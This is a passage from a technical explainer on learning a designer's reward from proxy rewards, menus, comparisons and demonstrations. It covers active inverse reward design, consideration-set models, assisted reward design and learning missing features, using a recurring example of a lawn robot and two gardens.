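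| Go round | Go round | Above 5 | She had not considered going round in A |
| Cross | Cross | Below 3 | She had not considered crossing in B |
| Go round | Cross | Between 3 and 5 | She had not considered the better path in either garden |

Only the first result leaves the contradiction in place. Here, "a feature is missing" also covers a feature that is too coarse and a reward that combines the right features wrongly, because either would produce the same answers.

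How much the builder can learn from one answer depends on how careful Alice is. If the builder thinks two explanations are equally likely, the first might be that Alice considers any grass cell as bad as 7 steps and never thought of going round in A. The second might be that she considers a cell of her own grass only as bad as 1 step, and only the neighbour's grass much worse. At β = 1, she would choose to go round in A with probability 0.98 under the first explanation and 0.12 under the second. If she goes round, the odds are about 8 to 1 that an option was missing. If she crosses, they are about 49 to 1 that a feature is missing.

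These odds leave out a third explanation, that Alice knew about both paths in A and made a mistake when she wrote her function. If she really thinks grass is as bad as 6 steps, she will probably choose the path round it when she sees the two side by side, just as she would if an option had been missing. But if one of her old drafts sent Rob round in garden A and she replaced it, she did know about that path. Mistakes can also produce the first result in the table, though asking about a few more gardens makes that explanation less likely. Asking about the same garden again helps less, because Alice may remember her answer.

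She may also have changed her mind. Seeing the wheel tracks in a simulation could make her care about the lawn for the first time, or she may have reseeded it since she wrote the function. Her new answer would then differ from her old choice even though she had considered both paths. To check, the builder can repeat an earlier comparison in which she definitely saw both options. If that answer has changed too, the builder has reason to suspect changed preferences or carelessness, and less reason to think the assumed options are wrong.

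The comparison must also show the real garden. A diagram with only grass cells and step counts would leave out the fence between the two properties, and Alice might answer as if all the grass were hers.

The builder can test the agent's assumptions without waiting for it to raise a flag. The agent that assumed Alice could have 1, 3 or 5 grass cells, when she could really have only 5 or 6, raised no flag and wrongly concluded that she liked grass. If the builder shows her a path with 1 grass cell and a path with 5, she will almost certainly pick the path with 1, which contradicts the agent's conclusion.

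The agent should then correct its old inference and also add the new answer. If it only multiplies in the new likelihood, the two pieces of evidence cancel, leaving each direction at 50%. If it also replaces the assumed options in the first choice with 5 and 6, it gives "fewer is better" a probability of 99%.

### Menus that make the options known

Mindermann and colleagues' active inverse reward design avoids having to guess the choice set. The agent shows the designer a small menu of candidate reward functions, and she picks the one that produces the behaviour she likes best in the training environment. The agent then updates with the ordinary IRD formula, using the menu as the choice set, so the denominator has only one term per menu entry.

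A menu can also reveal preferences that a finished reward function can't. In the flight example, the agent never learned what Alice thought of overnight legs. Active IRD can offer her two reward functions that both ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 flight with an overnight leg and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 nonstop flight to both, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that avoiding an overnight leg matters more to her than the $2 difference in price.

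Comparing poor options adds information because the designer's favourite is only the top of her ranking. Suppose there are four possible proxies and she never makes a mistake. If she chooses from all four, the agent can observe only four outcomes, however often it asks. It can learn which of the 24 possible rankings is hers by offering the proxies in pairs instead.

The agent selects the menu from which it expects to learn the most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The expected information gain of a menu is

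gain = H(answer) − average over goals of H(answer | goal).

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what Alice will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her goal, averaged over its current beliefs about that goal. Without the second term, the agent would favour questions that Alice can only answer at random. In the extreme case, two functions send Rob along the same path, so Alice is equally likely to pick either, and knowing her goal wouldn't help the agent predict her answer. Both terms are then 1 bit, and the gain is zero.

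For comparison, suppose the agent considers grass costs of 2 and 6 equally likely, and β = 1. If it offers Alice both paths in garden A, the first term is 0.96 bits and the second is 0.56, so the expected gain is 0.41 bits, compared with 1 bit from a perfectly informative answer.

The agent could build more than 75 million menus of five from a pool of 100 reward functions, and searching them all would take too long. Mindermann and colleagues start with one randomly chosen function and repeatedly add whichever function increases the gain most, which takes about 500 evaluations. They also compute the behaviour of every function in the pool beforehand, so the agent doesn't have to plan while the designer waits.

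Large menus can be hard to answer when the reward functions differ in many weights at once. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also designed feature queries, in which the agent fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the remaining few, for instance with sliders. The agent again uses expected information gain to choose which weights to leave free and which values to give the others. The fixed values matter because they determine what behaviour the designer sees as she moves a slider. She can judge that behaviour directly, without having to know the correct weight.

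### What the simulations tested

Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds of query on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent picked one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the second, it moved through a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The agent asked up to 20 questions about a single training environment, then planned in 100 new ones using the average of its posterior. Regret was the true reward it lost in the new environments.

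The first comparison used randomly chosen menus of different sizes. Full IRD, in which the designer chooses from every available reward function, did better on the first question, but small menus led to lower regret after as few as five questions. By then the agent had mostly found the best behaviour in the training environment, so asking the designer for it again added little, while choices from small menus still showed how the designer ranked the alternatives.

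Choosing menus by information gain reduced regret much more than choosing them at random. Building a menu one function at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random menus for each question. For feature queries, optimising both the free weights and the fixed ones worked best, but choosing only the free weights carefully already worked well.

When the agent selected its menus actively and the true reward was nonlinear, larger menus substantially lowered the total regret over all the questions. Mindermann and colleagues note that this comparison assumes people answer large menus as accurately as small ones, which they consider unrealistic. They suggest trying large menus first and smaller ones later.

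Knowing which options the designer chose from does not make up for missing terms in the reward. In the test where one agent recovered interaction terms from linear proxies, another assumed the true reward was linear. It ended up with low uncertainty and high regret, like the garden agent that settled confidently on a grass cost of 4. Active IRD also can't learn a weight for a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was in Alice's case.

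The designer in all these tests was a program that chose its answers with the same exponential formula, and the same β of 0.5, that the agent used to interpret them. The results therefore show only how much an agent can learn when its model of the designer is exactly right. Mindermann and colleagues list studies with real designers as future work.

A real designer may not consider every option on a menu, so the menu may not show what she actually chose from. If she watches only the first two of five simulations and picks the better one, she has chosen from a set of two, like the peanut buyer Freedman and colleagues describe. A builder can reduce this risk by keeping menus short and making sure the designer watches every behaviour before she answers.

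If the designer does watch every option on a menu, a flag is easier to interpret. If her answers to several menus fit no hypothesis well, so that the best β is low, the assumed options are probably not the cause. The remaining explanations are carelessness and a problem with the assumed features.

But active IRD and other methods that choose questions to narrow down the weights won't necessarily ask the questions that produce such a flag. After a hundred contradictory pairs of gardens, the agent expects to gain less than 0.01 bits of information by showing Alice both paths in garden A.

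The builder can use the same formula with other hypotheses, such as the two earlier explanations, a missing option in A and a missing feature. The same question then has an expected gain of 0.66 bits. Asking about garden B would gain only 0.03 bits, because Alice would probably go round there under either explanation. Mindermann and colleagues did not test this extension of active IRD. It also requires the builder to think of the possible explanations first.

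### Inferring what she noticed

Sometimes the builder only has choices that people have already made, and can't ask them anything. Economists treat the options a person really considered as a hidden "consideration set". As in Manski's approach, the probability of a choice is then an average over the possible sets,

P(c) = Σ P(C considered) × P(c chosen from C).

The difficulty is to tell a dislike for an option from a failure to notice it.

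In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) study a simple model in which a person notices each option with its own fixed probability, then picks her favourite among those she has noticed, or chooses nothing if she notices none. They prove that her choice frequencies can determine both her preferences and the probability that she notices each option.

Suppose Alice prefers going round to crossing, but notices the path round only 40% of the time and the crossing path 90% of the time. When offered both, she goes round in 40% of cases, crosses in 54%, when she notices only the crossing path, and picks neither in the remaining 6%. An agent that assumed she always considered both paths would conclude that she prefers crossing.

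Removing one option at a time shows which one she prefers. Without the crossing path, she still goes round 40% of the time, because a worse option never reduces how often she picks a better one. Without the path round, she crosses 90% of the time, up from 54%. She must therefore prefer going round. How often she picks each option when it is the only one on offer also shows how often she notices it.

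One choice from each menu would not be enough to tell which options a person prefers. In the working-paper version of the article, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) discuss a set of choices among three options that fits two opposite preferences, because the person may have overlooked either of two options. With repeated choices, an observer can see whether the person chooses one option less often when another is added, and so tell which of the two is preferred.

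The result assumes that the chance of noticing an option does not depend on what else is on the menu. Manzini and Mariotti show that if this chance can vary freely from menu to menu, and the person sometimes picks each option, any preference order is compatible with any choice frequencies, so the observer can learn nothing about what she wants. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the choice frequencies for every possible menu.

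The person must also be able to choose nothing, because otherwise different preferences can produce the same choice frequencies. Suppose she keeps looking until she notices at least one option, and she goes round half the time. She may prefer going round but overlook it half the time, or prefer crossing but overlook that half the time. A builder who offers menus of reward functions should therefore include "none of these", which also lets the designer say that every behaviour on the menu is bad.

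*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses changes in price instead of changes in the menu. In standard choice models where people consider every option, raising the price of option A affects demand for B exactly as much as raising the price of B affects demand for A. This symmetry can fail if an option's price also affects whether people consider it.

One of their models has a default option that people keep unless something prompts them to look at the others. A designer might treat her current draft as the default. Suppose she looks at an alternative 30% of the time and, when she does, likes both equally. She then switches in 15% of cases. If the alternative improves by 2 steps, a designer with β = 1 who looks at it will pick it 88% of the time, but she still looks only 30% of the time, so she switches in 26% of cases. If her current draft gets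 worse by 2 steps instead, she may notice the problem and look at the alternative 60% of the time, so she switches in 53% of cases. If she always looked at the alternative, she would switch in 88% of cases after either change.

The size of this asymmetry shows how attention changes. Let μ be the probability that a person looks beyond the default, p₀ the price of the default, and pⱼ the price of another option j. If s₀ and sⱼ are the shares of people who choose each, then

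∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (1/sⱼ) × (∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ).

If people always consider every option, the two terms in the bracket are equal and the right-hand side is zero. The formula gives only the change in attention. To recover the level of attention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl need a further assumption, such as that everyone looks at the alternatives once the default is bad enough.

The researchers tested a related model, in which each product has its own chance of being considered, on 149 students. Each student made 50 choices from random selections of ten products in a university bookshop, with random prices, and actually received the result of one choice. The students had to look at each selection for at least 10 seconds. The researchers knew which products had been on screen but withheld this information from the model. They had also made expensive products more likely to appear.

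| What the analysis assumed about the options | Estimated effect of a $1 higher price on a product's appeal |
|---|---|
| Students considered all ten products | −0.054 |
| The true selections, known to the researchers | −0.173 |
| Unknown selections, estimated by maximum likelihood | −0.196 |
| Unknown selections, estimated by matching the asymmetries | −0.157 |

The analysis that assumed all ten products were available found less than a third of the true effect of price. Expensive products appeared more often, so students bought them more often, which made their dislike of high prices look weaker than it was. The two analyses that inferred which products were available came much closer. They were less reliable for individual products, and one of them clearly underestimated how often one product appeared.

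The students' preferences were real, but the researchers generated the selections with the same kind of model they then used to infer those preferences. The experiment therefore supports the method when the assumed model of attention is right. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that if their other assumptions fail, something else could cause an asymmetry that a researcher could mistake for a sign of inattention. Their models require, for example, that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to unobserved influences on preferences. This would fail if the same unrecorded factor made Alice dislike a path and made her more likely to overlook it. With more than a few options, the model also predicts a particular pattern of asymmetries, so a researcher can test the model against the data.

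Weaker assumptions give less precise answers. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* derives a range of preferences compatible with the data instead of a single estimate. In its application to car insurance, the model can explain households' choices only if more than three in four of them considered just some of the available deductibles. A range is useful to an agent because it doesn't hide the uncertainty about what the designer considered.

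All these methods need many choices, either by one person or by many people assumed to be similar. A company that records how hundreds of designers choose from menus might have enough data. Alice's two reward functions are far too few, so the agent's conclusions about what she noticed will depend heavily on its prior.

The two gardens show how far this can mislead the agent. Suppose it allows a 50% chance that Alice never considered going round in A, and considers every whole number of steps from 0 to 10 equally likely as the penalty for grass. At β = 1, her two choices raise the probability that she overlooked the path to 95%. They also raise the probability that the penalty exceeds 5 steps to 79%, compared with 20% for an agent that assumes she considered both paths. If she did overlook the path, this is a great improvement. But if she minds only the neighbour's grass, the agent has discounted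 good evidence from her own garden. Its model allowed for a missing option but not a missing feature, so it attributed the whole contradiction to the option. An agent that knows about ownership but assumes a fixed choice set would make the opposite mistake. The builder still has to show Alice both paths to find out which is missing.

### Looking for environments where the proxy fails

Menus and comparisons only cover environments that the designer or the builder has thought of. Assisted reward design, a method from He and Dragan, lets the agent propose new ones. After the designer writes a proxy reward, the agent infers a posterior over the true reward and draws a set of candidate environments from a simulator or a data set. It then shows her the environment in which her next proxy should most reduce its uncertainty. She can revise her proxy to work in all the environments so far, or write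 a separate one for the new environment.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane around other cars and obstacles. The reward had six features, including speed, distance from other vehicles and control effort. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than proposing random environments or those with the most traffic and obstacles near the car. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, there were only two other cars on the road, but the current reward function still made the car crash.

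Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. There was no known true reward to compare theirs with, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions and leaving the road. Reward functions written with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in the proposed environments than in those chosen for their difficulty, so the proposals were better at exposing failures. In several of the cases they rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules. In some of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle.

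This can bring either kind of error to the designer's attention. If Alice has only ever written functions that cross the grass, she will have to write one that goes round when she is given a garden where crossing is plainly bad, and the agent will then know that she can. If she dislikes what Rob does and no combination of weights fixes it, she learns that a feature is missing. But Alice has to notice this herself. The method assumes that some setting of the weights gives the right behaviour in every environment, and it chooses environments to find that setting. An agent without a feature for ownership can't tell a neighbour's garden from any other, so it would propose one only by chance. He and Dragan also offer no guarantee that the method finds the important failures, and it can't find any that involve something missing from the simulator.

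If the designer adds a feature, the agent can reuse her earlier proxies. It replays each one in the environment she wrote it for, measures the new feature along the resulting path, and computes a new posterior from all the proxies together. Once the agent can record who owns the grass, Alice's functions for the two gardens no longer contradict each other, because each provides evidence about a different weight.

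However, the published version of this update introduces an error in the assumed options. The denominator for each old proxy includes reward functions that use the new feature, although the designer couldn't have written them at the time. Suppose Rob's route crosses a cell of Alice's grass and then a cell of her neighbour's, and going round either one takes 3 extra steps. For Alice, crossing her own grass is as bad as 1 extra step, and crossing the neighbour's is as bad as 4. If her reward function has a single weight for grass, Rob crosses both cells or neither. Crossing both is as bad as 5 extra steps and going round both takes 6, so she sensibly writes a function that makes Rob cross both. After she adds ownership as a feature, the agent assumes that she could have had Rob cross only her own grass, which would have been as bad as 4 extra steps. It takes her old choice as evidence that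 crossing the neighbour's grass is less bad than 3 extra steps. To avoid this, the agent should compare each old proxy only with functions that use the features she had when she wrote it.

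## Teaching the agent a missing feature

Alice can program a feature for ownership if she has a map of the property boundaries. Other features are harder to write down. A person who pushes a robot arm away from her face knows when it is far enough away, but she may have no formula for that distance, which is larger in front of her than at her sides. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot learns such a feature from movements the person demonstrates, then uses the feature to reinterpret the push it could not explain. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to rewards that a person teaches from scratch.

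### From an unexplained push to a new feature

The procedure has five steps.

1. Someone pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β from the wasted effort in the push. If β is below a threshold, which Bobu and colleagues set at 0.1 without much tuning, the robot pauses its task.
2. The robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements along which the missing feature steadily decreases.
3. It turns each trace into pairs of states, with the state that should have the higher feature value first.
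4. It trains a small neural network to reproduce these orderings. The network is the new feature.
5. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the original push, and updates the weight.

To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She does this several times, from different heights and in different directions. The robot assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest, unless she enters percentages to show that it covers only part of the range.

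A trace ranks its states without assigning them numbers, so people don't have to judge exact values. It still provides a lot of data. Traces in the experiments averaged 31 states, and 31 states form 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs that should have equal values (45 of starting states and 45 of final states).

The network φ gives each state s a number. The Bradley–Terry model, which earlier compared the scores of two answers, turns two such numbers into the probability that s ranks above s′:

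P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, added up over all the ordered pairs:

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′).

If the network gives the first state a value 1 higher than the second, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. Equal values add 0.69, and a difference of 1 in the wrong direction adds 1.31. Training therefore pushes the values apart in the right order. For a pair that should have equal values, the loss includes the terms for both orders, and their sum is smallest when the values are the same. Because there are few of these pairs, Bobu and colleagues add each one to the data five times and multiply its loss by 10.

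The final step compares the robot's planned path with the path after the push:

θ ← θ − α[Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)].

Here θ holds the weights, Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the update. The weights act as costs, so if the push lowered the total of the laptop feature, the cost of being near the laptop goes up. The robot changes only the weight of the feature that changed most, normally the new one, because people find it easier to correct one thing at a time.

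Bobu and colleagues expect their learned features to work with any method that infers a reward from features, but they tested the features only with corrections and demonstrations, not with proxy rewards. For Alice, the equivalent of the last step would be to recompute the posterior from her two functions, as He and Dragan do when a designer adds a feature. If a cell of her own grass counts as 1 step and a cell of the neighbour's as 9, as before, a correct ownership feature raises the probability of her two choices at β = 1 from 0.07 to 0.86. At β = 3 the probability is above 0.99, so the flag disappears.

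But that feature could be awkward to teach with traces. Alice might start Rob in the middle of the neighbour's lawn and drive it out to the road. Ownership changes only at the fence, but the loss favours a value that falls with every step. The network would probably learn something like depth inside the neighbour's garden, so it would rate a cell near the fence as less bad than one in the middle. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may find features that change so suddenly cumbersome to teach.

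### Experts, novices and deep inverse reinforcement learning

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether the network learned the intended feature. Someone who knew the algorithm recorded 20 traces on a real arm for each of four features, and 40 for each of two harder ones. The researchers then compared the learned feature with the true one in 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from any trace. The trained network's errors were much lower than an untrained network's (F(1,113) = 372, p < 0.0001) and fell as the number of traces grew. Four traces were enough for height above the table and distance from a laptop. A penalty for passing over or between two objects needed more, and with ten traces the network had learned only its general shape.

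Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three of the features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse. Each gave ten traces per feature after practising on a different feature. The features learned from their traces were far better than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096), though the study was too small to show that the two are equally good.

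The main comparison was with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which uses complete demonstrations of the task to train a neural network that computes the reward directly from raw measurements, such as the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects. In one set of tasks, the robot lacked a single feature and knew two others, one of them irrelevant. The feature method used up to ten traces and a correction, while deep inverse reinforcement learning used up to ten demonstrations and the known features. In another set, the robot started with no features. The feature method used up to ten traces and one demonstration per feature, while deep inverse reinforcement learning used up to ten demonstrations per feature. Demonstrations were about twice as long as traces, so deep inverse reinforcement learning was trained on more recorded states in both sets.

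The table shows how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The last column, calculated from the F values, shows how much of the variation in error the choice of method accounts for once the analysis has removed the effects of its other factors, such as the task.

| What the person taught | Who taught it | Method with lower error | Test | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert | Feature traces | F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001 | 36% |
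| One missing feature | 12 novices | Feature traces | F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001 | 40% |
| One to three features, from scratch | Expert | Feature traces | F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001 | 22% |
| One to three features, from scratch | 12 novices | No significant difference | Not reported | Not reported |

The expert's results come from repeated samples of the same recordings, so they give little information about how much expert teachers differ. The novices taught only the features, and an expert supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights.

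When novices taught every feature, their errors seem to have added up until the advantage was gone. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because they used a mouse in a simulator while deep inverse reinforcement learning had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. Still, it shows that poor features can cancel the benefit of teaching features separately.

The gain in behaviour was also much smaller than the gain in reward accuracy. With one missing feature, the choice of method accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the true reward of the robot's paths (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001), although that variation includes differences between 100 pairs of start and goal positions. With features taught from scratch, Bobu and colleagues found a significant difference in behaviour only after leaving out the easiest task. For the other two tasks they report p = 0.0097, but their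 F value, F(1,397) = 5.75, corresponds to about 0.017. A more accurate reward matters most in places the robot has not yet visited, and 100 ordinary paths across a table may include few of them.

### A feature that does not carry over to a new place

Suppose Alice has taught Rob about the neighbour's ground in gardens where the neighbour always lived to the west. The network may have learned to recognise ground to the west rather than the neighbour's ground. When Alice corrects Rob in a garden with the neighbour to the east, β is low again. A robot that always responds to a low β by asking for new traces would learn a second feature for the same concern.

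*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that distinguishes a missing feature from one that did not move with its object. The robot must know which object has moved since training and how far. After an unexplained push, it shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back by that distance, so that they pass the object's old position as they passed the new one. It then recomputes its confidence for each feature. High confidence means the feature belongs to the object, and the robot moves the feature to the object's new position. If confidence is low for every feature, the robot asks the person to teach a new one.

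They tried this with a simulated arm carrying coffee past a laptop that had moved. The arm had learned one feature around the laptop and another around a vase, without knowing which object each depended on. Near the laptop's new position, both features were zero along both the planned and corrected paths, so neither could explain the push that corrected the arm's path. After the shift, the laptop feature totalled 20.13 along the planned path and 18.6 along the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. Because the push had reduced the laptop feature, the robot moved that feature to the new position.

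This example, with two objects and two features, is the only experiment. Lourenço and colleagues ran no participant study and report no error rates, so it is unclear how often the test would identify the wrong feature. The test also assumes that each push concerns only one feature. It doesn't cover features the robot learned badly from too little data, or cases where the robot's model of how people choose is wrong.

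Shifting a feature to a new position works for a laptop, which keeps its shape when it moves. The next neighbour's garden may differ in outline as well as position, so Alice would do better to record traces in several gardens from the start. Bobu and colleagues did the same with a laptop, recording traces with it in several places when they wanted the feature to work in a new place.

### A feature on the list that people demonstrated badly

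Sometimes the agent already has the right feature but has seen too little evidence about it. Merker and colleagues' method, in which the robot names features that vary between demonstrations and asks about them, is meant for this case. To find the features the person most probably neglected, the robot compares every possible subset of the feature list. Eight features have 256 subsets, so a language model first removes the features that are irrelevant to the task.

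When the robot combines the new demonstrations with the old ones, it assumes a low β for the doubtful feature in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. It assumes the opposite for the other features.

In the user study, naming the feature helped mainly because it justified trusting the new demonstrations on that feature and discounting them on the rest. Each of the 12 participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features in three conditions: with the feature named, without guidance, and after watching the robot's current behaviour. Watching the robot first lowered the learned reward by 0.016, about as much as giving no guidance. Without different values of β for the named feature and the rest, demonstrations given after the feature was named also lowered it, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues used the different values in all three conditions, the conditions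 no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183).

Participants did not find the task less demanding when the robot named the feature (F(2,22) = 0.76, p = 0.48). Five preferred having the robot name the feature, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

### Asking for a comparison instead

Asking for another demonstration relies on a person who has already struggled to show the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better.

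Earlier methods start such questions from the posterior learned from the demonstrations, including its errors about the neglected features. The robot then wastes its first questions correcting those errors. Merker and colleagues instead edit the posterior before the first question. They approximate it with a normal distribution and treat each kind of feature differently.

| How the demonstrations covered the feature | Starting estimate of its weight | Initial certainty |
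|---|---|---|
| Well | The estimate from the demonstrations | As in the demonstrations |
| Badly | Zero | None, so only the answers count |
| Not at all, because it is irrelevant | Zero | Higher the more likely a language model considers it irrelevant |

The robot then chooses questions by expected information gain, as in active inverse reward design. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so it tends to ask about trajectories that differ in those features. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

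In simulations with two kitchen and table scenes, the edited posterior led to 13.0% better normalised reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. These figures are averages over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest difference in any one combination was 30.8%, after four questions.

Twelve people then answered ten questions about each of two neglected features in each of four conditions: with neither the edited posterior nor an explanation, with either one alone, and with both. Both additions improved the learned reward, and the effects were large and consistent across people (partial η² = 0.92 for the posterior and 0.87 for the explanation, both p < 0.001). Each helped more when combined with the other (η² = 0.58, p = 0.002). The last column of the earlier table also uses partial η², but here each person serves as their own comparison,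 which removes much of the noise and makes high values easier to reach. The researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when the robot has to identify them itself. In the simulations, wrongly classing a well-demonstrated feature as neglected discarded good evidence and made the reward worse until the answers had replaced that evidence.

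Explanations can also make the learned reward worse. Suppose Rob is unsure about gravel and asks Alice to consider only gravel when she compares two routes. Rob can learn from her answers that she dislikes it, but not how many extra steps she would accept to avoid it. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but after more questions the learned reward got worse because the weight on that feature kept growing relative to the others. The robot should therefore ask a few focused questions and then some in which the person considers every feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention in this way but have not yet tested it.

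It is only partly settled whether comparisons are easier than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload ratings with those of the 12 people who had guided a real arm in the earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for comparisons (3.8 against 31.7, p = 0.002), but the difference in overall workload was not significant (17.4 against 24.2, p = 0.205). Merker and colleagues did not test whether comparisons or demonstrations produce a better reward for the same effort.

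Both methods assume that the list of candidate features contains everything the person cares about, so they correct only the weights. With Alice's two gardens, they could easily make matters worse. She crosses the grass in one and avoids it in the other, so the robot may conclude that she demonstrated the grass feature badly and ask her to concentrate on it. Her new answers would contradict each other in the same way, because the robot has no feature for ownership and cannot ask about it. A builder should therefore use these methods only after ruling out a missing feature. The method of Lourenço and colleagues can also start from an incomplete list, because it requests a new feature when none of the existing ones fits.

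### Moving an object instead of the robot

When a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, she also changes its distance from the cup next to the laptop, its distance from the edge of the table, and the length of its path. Any of these could explain her correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets her move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she rearranges a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Since only the laptop has moved, it must be the reason for her correction.

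People can also use edits to express wishes about two objects the robot isn't touching. For example, they can't show that a cup should stay away from a laptop by moving the arm alone.

Ngui and colleagues tested the idea in a scene with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. They compared the network from feature expansive reward learning with three networks of their own. From traces in which the robot moved, all four networks learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had originally stood, and none learned that only the laptop mattered. From traces in which the laptop moved, a network given the robot's position relative to each object learned a feature close to the true one. Two networks that had to work out those relative positions themselves learned to avoid too wide an area. The original network still did not connect the feature with the laptop,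 so edits help only if the network's inputs can represent what the person changed.

In another scene, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The original network had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The networks that learned relations themselves had close to zero error with the closed cup, but the researchers had specified in advance that a cup could be open or closed. These methods can learn a new feature only from attributes that someone has already chosen to record.

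The authors made all the traces themselves, ran each condition with five random seeds, and reported the errors only as graphs. They did no user study, so nobody knows yet whether people would find such edits natural or give good ones.

Edits might suit reward designers, who often work in a simulator. Alice could keep Rob's route across the neighbour's grass and move the boundary until that grass was hers. The route would have the same number of steps and grass cells, so neither could explain why it had become acceptable. Rob's distance from the fence would change along with ownership, so she would need a second edit to separate the two.

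### Learning the reward from raw measurements

A builder could also leave the features unnamed. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a set of neural networks to compute the reward from the robot's state. People can teach the robot with demonstrations, corrections and rankings, in any order. The method slightly deforms each path a person shows and trains the networks to give the deformed versions a lower reward than the original. Features that the robot already knows can serve as additional inputs. Mehta and Losey report that their method learned people's tasks more accurately than the methods they compared it with, particularly when the task was new or unexpected.

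With this approach, nobody has to notice that a feature is missing or know how to teach it. If the robot measures the angle of a chair leg, the network can learn that the angle matters even if nobody listed it as a feature. But the method still assumes something about the person's options, that she would have rejected the slightly different paths. If she can't guide the arm precisely, one of those paths may be closer to what she wanted.

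Learning a reward directly from the raw state also takes more data, because many different functions of that state can explain the same few demonstrations. In experiments by Bobu and colleagues, deep inverse reinforcement learning eventually learned a reward that depended only on height above the table. But when the reward combined two or three features, it was less accurate with 20 or 30 demonstrations than the feature method was with ten traces per feature and two or three demonstrations. When one feature was missing, the error of deep inverse reinforcement learning did not fall steadily between one and ten demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues think much more data might close the gap, but a designer would have to supply it by writing reward functions for dozens of environments.

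Flexible networks can hide a problem too. A network that can attach reward to any difference between Alice's two gardens, such as the colour of a shed, will fit both of her choices even if it attaches reward to the wrong difference, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. The network also can't learn about ownership if Rob's measurements leave out property boundaries.

### Checking a new feature before relying on it

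Feature expansive reward learning assumes that the person knows what she was trying to correct, which is reasonable if she has just pushed a robot. But Alice may have written her two functions months apart, and a flag shows her only that they conflict. Watching the robot may not be enough to find the cause. Participants in the study by Merker and colleagues who saw the robot's current behaviour frequently misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though the researchers had told them all four goals of the task. The novices who taught features to the simulated arm had an easier task because Bobu and colleagues told them which features to teach. Some concerns, such as comfort, may be too abstract to show in a trace.

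A person who knows which feature she means can still teach the robot the wrong one. A full description of the arm and the objects took 97 numbers, and networks trained on all of them often learned accidental correlations. Bobu and colleagues cut the description to 36 numbers and in their main experiments used only the positions or only the orientations, whichever suited the feature. This in effect told the robot in advance what kind of feature to look for. When the robot had to choose between positions and orientations itself, it chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and a wrong choice made the learned feature worse.

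They suggest two checks before a robot accepts a new feature. It could show the person what it has learned, or rerun the confidence test with the new feature on the list. The second check is weak if the robot reuses the data that first suggested a feature was missing, because any feature that separates the two gardens would pass. For example, if only the neighbour's garden has a pond, a network that has learned to recognise ponds instead of ownership gives Alice's two choices the same probability of 0.86, with a grass penalty of 9 steps near a pond and 1 step elsewhere.

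The same weakness lets the number of features grow. Each new contradiction can lead to a new feature, whose weight the agent has to estimate from the same few functions. If every garden that causes trouble gets its own feature, the agent can explain everything Alice has written without being able to predict anything about the next garden. Lourenço and colleagues designed their test partly to slow this growth, although their method also adds a feature when a new copy of a familiar object appears.

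Testing the feature on a garden that was not used to learn it is a much stronger check. Suppose Alice owns a garden with a pond, where crossing one grass cell saves 3 steps. She writes a function for it, and Rob crosses the grass. At β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.88 under the ownership feature and 0.0025 under the pond feature, so one more function, written for the right garden, favours the correct feature by about 350 to 1.

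## Whether cautious planning still protects when the model is wrong

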